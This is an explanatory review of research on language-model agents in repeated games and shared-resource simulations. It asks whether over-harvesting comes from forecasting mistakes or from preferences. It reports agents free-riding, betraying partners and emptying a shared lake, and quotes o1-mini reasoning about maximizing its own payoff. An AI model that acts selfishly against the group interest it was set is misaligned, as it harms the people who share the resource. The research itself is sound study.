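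Predicting what someone will do also takes more than knowing what they believe. In the short stories in *SimpleToM* (2024), the reader knows a fact that a character doesn't. For example, a shopper picks up a packet of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. A model may correctly answer that she does not know, yet predict that she will complain to the staff instead of paying. Frontier models of the time were much better at identifying what characters knew than at predicting or judging their behaviour. In a commons, an agent with this weakness could recognise that its neighbour thinks the lake is full and still fail to predict a large catch.

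### Correct forecasts that models did not use

In all these tests the model answers questions about other people but does not act itself. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) examined both prediction and acting on the prediction in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. If both choose football, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

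The partner was a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds. It therefore matched its partner only half the time and earned 50 points, while a player that followed the pattern from the start would have earned 85.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next choice, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it watched the same game as an outsider. Its play stayed the same when they changed the names of the options, the currency of the payoffs or the story around the game.

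Akata and colleagues first reported these GPT-4 results in 2023, and some later models coordinate much better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which used the same type of game, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end and GPT-4o coordinated moderately well. Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated, but its choices alone don't show whether it had mispredicted its partner.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed separate measures for the two abilities. They call the ability to predict another agent's behaviour literal theory of mind, and measure it by the share of correct predictions. They call the ability to adapt to that behaviour functional theory of mind, and measure it by regret, the payoff a model loses compared with the best possible play against the same partner. Over T rounds, the average regret is

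(1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where rₜ is what the model earned in round t and r*ₜ is what the best strategy would have earned. They also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

The models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1.

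| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Falcon-40B | 96.2% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2-70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played barely better than chance. In early experiments, Riemer and colleagues found that common open models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This strategy protects a player from a clever opponent, but it misses the opportunity to beat one that always plays the same move.

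The researchers asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, so a model choosing its move had no written prediction to work from and may not have made one at all. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents in GovSim may have failed in a similar way, since the model could calculate the sustainability threshold when asked but did not keep to it when choosing a harvest. Researchers have since begun building benchmarks for functional theory of mind, including *EnactToM* (2026), which tests agents that act in a physical or simulated space.

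### Comparing a move with the model's own forecast

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) makes this comparison for newer models. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games with two actions and randomly drawn payoffs. The opponent chose each action with a fixed probability, which the models had to infer from its past moves.

The researchers estimated each model's beliefs by asking it to state the opponent's probabilities and by training a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probe's estimates were closer to the truth than the stated ones. Playing the best reply to the probe's estimates would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games.

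That figure makes the failure look worse than it was. With two actions, even a random player chooses the better one half the time, so the models are unlikely to have chosen the worse one in 95% of games. The comparison uses the probability a model assigns to each action, so any probability on the worse action counts as room for improvement.

Llama's payoff was 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play. If the stakes were equal in every game, an agent could get this result by choosing the better action about two times in three. Llama would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap if it had played the best reply to the probe's estimates. Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the models' stated beliefs and when they considered only each model's most probable action.

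The probe may have picked up little more than a count of past moves, rather than a forecast the models could readily use, because a simple predictor given only the game's history estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well. But the information had some influence on play. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

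Part of Llama's problem was a bias toward the label A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was labeled A, and a much lower probability when it was labeled B. An agent that states its harvest in tons cannot make this mistake, so the loss in these games may be larger than the loss to expect in a commons.

For GPT-5.4 mini, the researchers could compare moves only with stated beliefs. Best replies to the model's own forecasts would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. This newer model therefore usually acted well on its forecasts when it had two actions, but was noticeably less reliable with three. A GovSim agent can choose from 101 whole-ton harvests, so an exact best reply is harder to find, but missing it by one ton is usually a much smaller mistake than choosing the wrong one of three unrelated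 actions.

### When the other player is harder to predict

The evidence that models predict well but act badly comes mostly from games against opponents that repeat one move, alternate between moves or choose moves with fixed odds. These opponents are easy to predict, so they are a weak test of forecasting. A neighbour in a commons, by contrast, can change its behaviour in response to the agent's actions.

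In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested models against adaptive opponents in a two-action game of hide-and-seek. The seeker gains a point when both players choose the same action and loses one when their actions differ, while the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Some opponents were programs that estimated what the other player would do next, and the more advanced ones also modeled how that player learned. Because the researchers knew the programs' rules, they could calculate what a program predicted and how likely it was to choose each action.

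GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when it had to infer what the opponent expected. Random choices would have been right in about 27. When the researchers supplied the opponent's true expectation, GPT-5.4 was right in 52 of 54. It still had to predict the opponent's next move from that expectation and choose a reply, so its main weakness here was inferring the expectation. The improvement is large, though the comparison covers only six matches.

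Asking GPT-5.4 to write down the opponent's expectation before forecasting its move did not reliably improve the forecasts. Those written expectations had about twice the squared error of a constant guess. The model had trouble forming a correct belief about its opponent, although it could use one.

A model can play better without forecasting better. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves, and its scores improved in both roles against the opponent used in training, but its forecasts were still less accurate than a constant guess. When they trained the model directly on forecasting, it forecast well when it was given the opponent's type and settings. Without that information, its squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.052.

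A model's forecasts can also lag behind the evidence as a game goes on. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, updates to the models' probed beliefs matched the new evidence less and less closely. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and ideal updates had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too weakly. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, deteriorated more slowly. In GovSim, an agent that reacted too weakly late in a game might keep trusting a neighbour that had started taking more.

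Mistaken forecasts may do most harm when cooperation is the best reply. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined games against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The model misjudged its opponent in almost half of the rounds. When it judged its opponent correctly, it learned to cooperate. Mistakes mattered less against opponents it was best to betray, because the model already preferred betrayal when unsure.

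An agent with the same default in a commons would overfish unless it recognised that its neighbours were showing restraint. However, the link between belief and action does not prove that the belief caused the action, because a model already inclined to cooperate might also be more likely to describe its opponent as cooperative.

### Asking for the forecast first

If models can predict another agent's move but don't do so before choosing their own, asking them to predict first should help. Akata and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, and it began to alternate with its partner from round 5. They then had 195 people play ten rounds of that game and ten of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. Predicting first led to more matching choices in the Battle of the Sexes and higher scores for the people. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual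 cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not clearly change.

The technique is less reliable with other models and opponents. Xie and colleagues asked models to write down the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's average score per 50-round match by 9 points as a hider and 1.7 as a seeker, though the seeker gain could be chance. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by 26.8 points as a seeker and 31.9 as a hider against a simple opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones. The hider instructions were ambiguous and the prompts differed in other ways, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

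Sobotka and colleagues instead put the probe's estimate into the prompt. The models' choices changed a lot, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. Writing a forecast down makes a model more likely to use it, which may do harm if the forecast is wrong or the model responds to it poorly.

An agent that predicts another agent's behaviour correctly and responds correctly may still not cooperate. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner in the prisoner's dilemma would betray it once and cooperate in every other round, GPT-4 betrayed the partner in every round, which earned it the most points. Similarly, an agent that expects its neighbours to leave plenty of fish may take a large catch if it cares little about later months.

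Li and Shirado found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that reasoning models cooperated less than other models across several economic games, and that groups containing more of them earned less in repeated play. The same need not happen in GovSim, because a patient agent that correctly expects others to limit their harvests has a selfish reason to limit its own. In a single round of a public goods game, by contrast, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

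### From one opponent to four neighbours

Forecasts in a commons have to be more precise than in most of these games. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 should choose football whenever the chance that its partner will do so is above 7/17, or about 41%, so forecasts of 45% and 95% lead to the same choice. In the lake, even a small forecasting error changes how much seems safe to harvest.

The agent also has to forecast four neighbours' harvests. If it typically misjudges each by 2 tons and the errors are independent, they partly cancel out and the typical error in the total is 4 tons. If it misjudges all four in the same direction, as may happen when the neighbours are copies of one model, the error is 8 tons, almost its entire equal share of a full lake.

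Xie and colleagues' method could show whether agents in a commons fail mainly at predicting others' harvests or at choosing their own in response. Researchers would replace the four neighbours with programs, tell the agent exactly how much each was about to take, and compare its harvest with the best response. GPT-5.4's hide-and-seek results suggest that a recent model might do well when given this information. But the reward in hide-and-seek is immediate, so those results do not show how a model would weigh this month's fish against next month's.

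Five copies choosing at the same time pose a further problem, because their catches aren't yet fixed and so can't be revealed. Each agent's harvest depends on its forecast of the others' harvests, which depend on their own forecasts. Learning from past catches can make this problem worse.

Suppose the lake is full and each agent takes as much as it thinks it can without shrinking the stock. Each agent expects every neighbour to take 9 tons in the first month and to repeat its last catch after that. In the first month each of the five takes 14 tons, leaving 30, which double to 60. In the second month each expects the others to take a total of 56 tons, far above the threshold of 30, so all five take nothing and the lake refills. In the third month each expects the others to take nothing again and concludes that it can safely take 50 tons. The five ask for 250 tons and empty the lake.

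Every agent in this example responds correctly to its forecast, and its forecasting rule would work well if its neighbours' catches stayed the same. Better responses would not save the group. Asking for a forecast before each harvest could make this pattern more likely. *Theory of Scene* found lower total gains when copies of one model predicted each other and then chose their best responses.

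## Telling a mistake from a preference

An agent that shrinks the stock may have misjudged regrowth, later months or its neighbours' catches, or it may have deliberately put its own gain first. Economists call this an identification problem because several explanations predict the same behaviour, so researchers cannot choose between them from the behaviour alone.

### Two agents that each take 18 tons

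Suppose the lake holds 100 tons, and one agent expects the other four to take 32 tons in total. It wants the largest catch that won't shrink the stock, so it takes 18. The others actually take 48. Together the five remove 66 tons, and the remaining 34 double to 68.

A second agent in the same position correctly expects the others to take 48 tons. Only 2 tons would be safe, but it takes 18 anyway. The stock falls to 68 in both cases, and the cases differ only in the forecasts the agents stated beforehand.

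The second agent's correct forecast rules out one mistake, but others are still possible. If it believed that fish triple each month, it would expect the remaining 34 tons to refill the lake and would think 18 tons safe. If it knew that they double, it may have cared little about next month, or it may never have calculated what 34 tons would grow to.

Simple greed is a poor explanation for the agent's 18-ton catch. If its neighbours keep taking 48 tons a month, the agent can catch at most 20 more tons next month before the lake is empty, for a total of 38, whereas it could have taken 52 at once. A selfish agent that understood the lake would therefore have asked for much more than 18 tons.

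A harvest is a mistake only in relation to a goal. GovSim's instructions tell agents to seek a high income over many months. An agent that empties a lake its neighbours would have preserved has failed at that goal, however selfish it is. Where the instructions set no goal, researchers have to infer the agent's goal from the same choices they are trying to explain.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

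In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate preferences and mistakes together. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and simultaneously chose a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt stated the partner's rule, the number of rounds and the effect of each choice on an environmental score, so the agent did not have to guess them.

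In the public goods game, players could give up tokens to benefit each other. In the collective-risk game, they had to contribute enough as a group to avoid a possible loss. In the common-pool game, they chose how much effort to put into harvesting a shared stock. The researchers created 500 scenarios for each game, varying the payoffs, the number of rounds and the partner's behaviour.

Their model has one part for what the agent values:

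U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + eE] / 10

X is the agent's total earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the environmental outcome. The altruism parameter a is the share of the agent's concern for money that goes to the partner's earnings. The weights m, q and e set the importance of money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The weight q is negative for an agent that likes inequality.

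The other part describes how the agent turns those values into choices. It contains a discount factor, a probability of planning only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, a rate of random lapses and a measure of how reliably the agent picks the better-valued actions. The chance of choosing a particular action is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/11

where ε is the lapse rate and ω the probability of one-round planning. P_full and P_one are the chances of choosing that action under full and one-round planning, and 11 is the number of actions. Abels and colleagues started from the assumption that agents plan ahead and rarely slip, and let the observed choices move the estimates away from it.

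Such a model can separate the two parts. Suppose, for example, that each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner. In the last round, a selfish agent would lose 0.4 on every token it contributed, so it contributes nothing, while an agent that values both players' earnings equally contributes everything.

In earlier rounds, if the partner copies the agent's previous contribution, giving up 0.4 now brings 0.8 in the next round, so even a selfish agent should contribute unless it discounts the next round by more than half. An agent that contributes nothing has probably failed to plan ahead or cares little about later rounds. The last round reveals its preferences without this ambiguity because no later round follows.

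The researchers also gave each model 15 tests of one-off choices, such as dividing tokens between itself and a passive recipient. When the models had no instructions about what to value, the tests and the games gave very different estimates of their preferences. All three models valued the other person's earnings about as much as their own in the tests, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. The environmental weight was high in the tests and close to zero in the common-pool game.

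Abels and colleagues found that the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted even in final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for. Trouble with planning several rounds ahead therefore cannot fully explain the gap.

Errors did matter, though. In further runs, the researchers gave the language models 24 descriptions of what to value and checked how well versions of their own model predicted choices in unseen scenarios. On most measures, the full model did better than both a version that estimated preferences but assumed near-perfect decisions and a version that allowed errors but assumed that the agents valued exactly what their instructions described. But the paper has no table of the fitted discount factors, planning probabilities or lapse rates, so readers cannot tell how much of the error came from short horizons and how much from careless choices.

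The common-pool estimates also apply only partly to a lake like GovSim's. In the game that produced them, the stock regrows by a fixed amount, however much is left, unless it collapses. In one of the game's two variants, the stock has no effect on earnings, even after the players destroy it. A low environmental weight in that variant means the agent did not protect a stock it did not depend on.

Self-interest could also produce restraint, because crowding lowers the return on effort. In some scenarios, harvesting yields a net gain only while the two players' combined effort stays below 18. If the partner chooses 6, the agent earns the most that round by also choosing 6 rather than 10, so its choice would look considerate even if the agent cared only about its own tokens.

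The most direct evidence on over-harvesting comes from agents told to care only about the environment. Their estimated environmental weight averaged 0.985 in the collective-risk game and 0.879 in the public goods game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool game. In that game, the agents may not have adopted the assigned goal, or they may have failed to turn it into suitable harvests. The game may also have offered too few choices that distinguish one goal from another.

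Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from errors. If an agent wrongly predicted its partner's behavior, the method could classify the resulting choices as a preference. Disclosing the partner's rule reduces this risk, but the agent can still misread the rule. The fitted values also predicted choices in other games fairly well, which suggests that they capture something stable. That could be a preference or a consistent misreading of payoffs.

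### Reasoning models that keep their tokens

Stronger evidence for preference comes from a game in which agents need no forecast to act selfishly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two institutions, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. The simulation multiplied each institution's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members.

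If all seven agents join the same institution, each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Rewards and punishments aside, an agent therefore earns the most in any one round by contributing nothing, whether or not its forecast is right.

The prompts set no goal. The table counts a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Mean contribution | Free-riding | Mean payoff per round |
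|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 29.52% | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 7.24% | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.43% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.33% | 39.83 |

The five rows for o1 and o3-mini cover reasoning models. Most of them free-rode at least sometimes, and the others never did. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning come from single runs, so they are much less certain than the o1-mini figures, which are averages of five runs.

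o1-mini's explanations also point to preference. In one, the agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", though nobody had told it to maximize its own payoff. It also understood the payoff rule, so ignorance probably doesn't explain its choice.

Llama-3.3-70B's generosity is harder to interpret. In a published explanation, it reasoned that contributing all 20 tokens would maximize the project's earnings and so its own payoff. But in a project with seven members, those 20 tokens return fewer than 5 to the contributor. The model also mentioned rewards from other agents, which might make up the difference, but in its main argument it confused the group's gain with its own. Mistakes can therefore cause cooperation as well as overharvesting.

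The main objection to applying these results to a fishery is that a public goods game has no regrowing stock. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, their agents contribute to a common good instead of extracting from one. An agent that keeps its tokens does not reduce what the project can yield in the next round, so it has no later loss to avoid. In GovSim's lake, the same preference that leads o1-mini to contribute nothing could lead it to fish carefully.

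GPT-4o-mini's results are also evidence against a fixed preference. The model never free-rode in this game, but its GovSim groups emptied the lake in the first month. A general unwillingness to cooperate would have shown up in both. GovSim's instruction to pursue income may have changed the model's preference, or the model may have failed to work out that its income depended on next month's fish.

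Borah tested models in commons games where the resource does regrow, and asked them questions about the skills each game requires. When all agents had equal power, the models that answered more accurately also tended to survive longer. But in the game with a powerful king and misrepresentation, Borah found that models scored high on all four skills and still had low survival rates because of how the king behaved. Inability to calculate cannot explain that failure. The king may have failed to use the calculation, as Llama-3-70B did in GovSim, or it may have valued its own share more than the pool.

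### Instructions to be selfish or collective

If preferences cause over-harvesting, changing an agent's instructions should change its harvest. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to design a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program, which played the game without further input from the model. This made it practical to run groups of up to 256 agents.

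Half of the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using the word "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial". The other half asked for a Selfish one, using "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games.

In each of the commons game's 20 rounds, every agent chooses between a restrained harvest and one twice as large. If the resource is full and all agents choose the restrained harvest, they take half of it and it regrows completely. If they all choose the larger harvest, they take everything and it never recovers.

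The researchers measured the effect of the instructions by running every strategy against all possible sequences of the others' choices in a four-player, seven-round version of the game. Asking for a Collective strategy instead of a Selfish one raised the share of restrained harvests from 28% to 51% for Claude, from 12% to 33% for Gemini and from 15% to 67% for GPT.

However, strategies meant to benefit the group did not always do so. When Willis and colleagues put 64 of Gemini's Collective strategies together, the group reached only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best. Claude's and GPT's Collective groups did well at every size. Gemini may have interpreted the instruction less generously than the other models, or it may have written programs that did not achieve their purpose. The researchers kept any program that ran, even if its logic was poor.

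Selfish instructions did not always ruin the resource either. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four even when all four agents were Selfish. The game's equations may explain why small groups find it easier to sustain the resource. If one of four agents takes the large harvest from a full stock, the next round's stock falls by about 16%, and that agent bears a noticeable part of the loss. If one of 64 does so, the stock falls by less than 1%. An agent concerned only with its own payoff can therefore have reason to hold back in a small group but over-harvest in a large one.

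The results also depend on the wording of the instructions. In the commons game, when the word was "collective", all three models produced strategies closer to the Selfish ones than to those they produced for the other three Collective words. A researcher who had used only that word would have concluded that instructions hardly affect the models' strategies.

People may also choose selfish agents because those agents do well. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone who earned more. When the agents played the commons game in groups of 64, only 19% of users ended up with Collective agents, and total payoff fell to 15% of the possible range. In groups of four, the figures were 56% and 91%. Over-harvesting in the large groups therefore partly reflects what users chose, and better arithmetic would not necessarily prevent it. But the simulated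 agents were programs that could not rewrite themselves or talk to each other, so real agents might respond differently to a falling stock.

### Replacing one estimate at a time

A more direct way to tell a mistake from a preference is to correct an agent's estimates and see whether its harvest changes. The procedure below would change fewer things at once than the universalization sentence did. As in the test based on Xie and colleagues' method, programs would replace the four neighbours, but here their harvests would be fixed.

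1. Save the agent's memory just before a harvest and make copies, so that every test starts from the same point.
2. Let several copies choose a harvest without any extra questions.
3. Ask other copies how much each neighbour will take, what stock a given total harvest will leave next month, and how many more months the fishing will last.
4. Put the agent's own answers into the prompt unchanged and record its harvest. This shows whether merely stating an estimate affects the choice.
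5. Replace one answer with the true value, keep the others, and record the harvest again. Repeat this for each estimate, and then for every combination of them.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) uses a related method in a game where some players are secretly werewolves. It compared agents that had an explicit record of their beliefs with agents that did not, over 200 games each. The player acting as the witch tried to poison someone in 29 games without the record and in 11 with it. Poisonings of innocent players fell from 22 to 4, while correct ones stayed at 7. Paired runs can show how a belief affects an action, though this experiment added or removed the record of beliefs and did not replace the beliefs with the truth.

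The next table shows the results the procedure would give for the 100-ton lake if the neighbours took 48 tons in total. The first, second and fourth agents aim for the largest whole-ton catch that, by their own estimates, won't shrink the stock, while the third ignores that limit.

| Agent's estimates | Original harvest | True forecast of others | True regrowth | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
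| Others take 32, fish double | 18 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Others take 48, fish triple | 18 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Others take 48, fish double | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Others take 32, fish grow by half | 1 | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The fourth agent shows why researchers need to test combinations of corrections. It underestimates both how much its neighbours will catch and how fast the fish regrow, and the two errors nearly cancel out. Correcting only the growth rate raises its harvest from 1 ton to 18. Someone who tested only that correction might conclude that the agent becomes greedy once it knows the true growth rate.

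Researchers can correct an agent that is wrong about how many months are left, because that number is a fact. They should tell it that fishing will continue for at least a certain number of months, since naming the last month would give it a reason to empty the lake then. But there is no correct weight for the agent to give those months. A discount factor of 0.90, like the one that roughly matched the drained energy reserve, conflicts with an agent's instructions only if they tell it to value later income more than that.

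If an agent still takes too much when all its estimates are correct, it may be unable to combine them. Researchers could show it the results of each possible harvest, including next month's stock and its own income over the following months. An agent that still chooses an excessive harvest probably prefers it.

Changing the neighbours' catches would help to show what that preference is. If each neighbour takes 10 tons a month, a patient agent that wants income and an agent that wants to protect the lake should both take 10. If each neighbour takes 13, the patient agent that wants income does best by taking the remaining 48 tons at once, while the agent that wants to protect the lake should take nothing. An agent that moved from 10 tons to 48 would have been protecting its income when it took 10.
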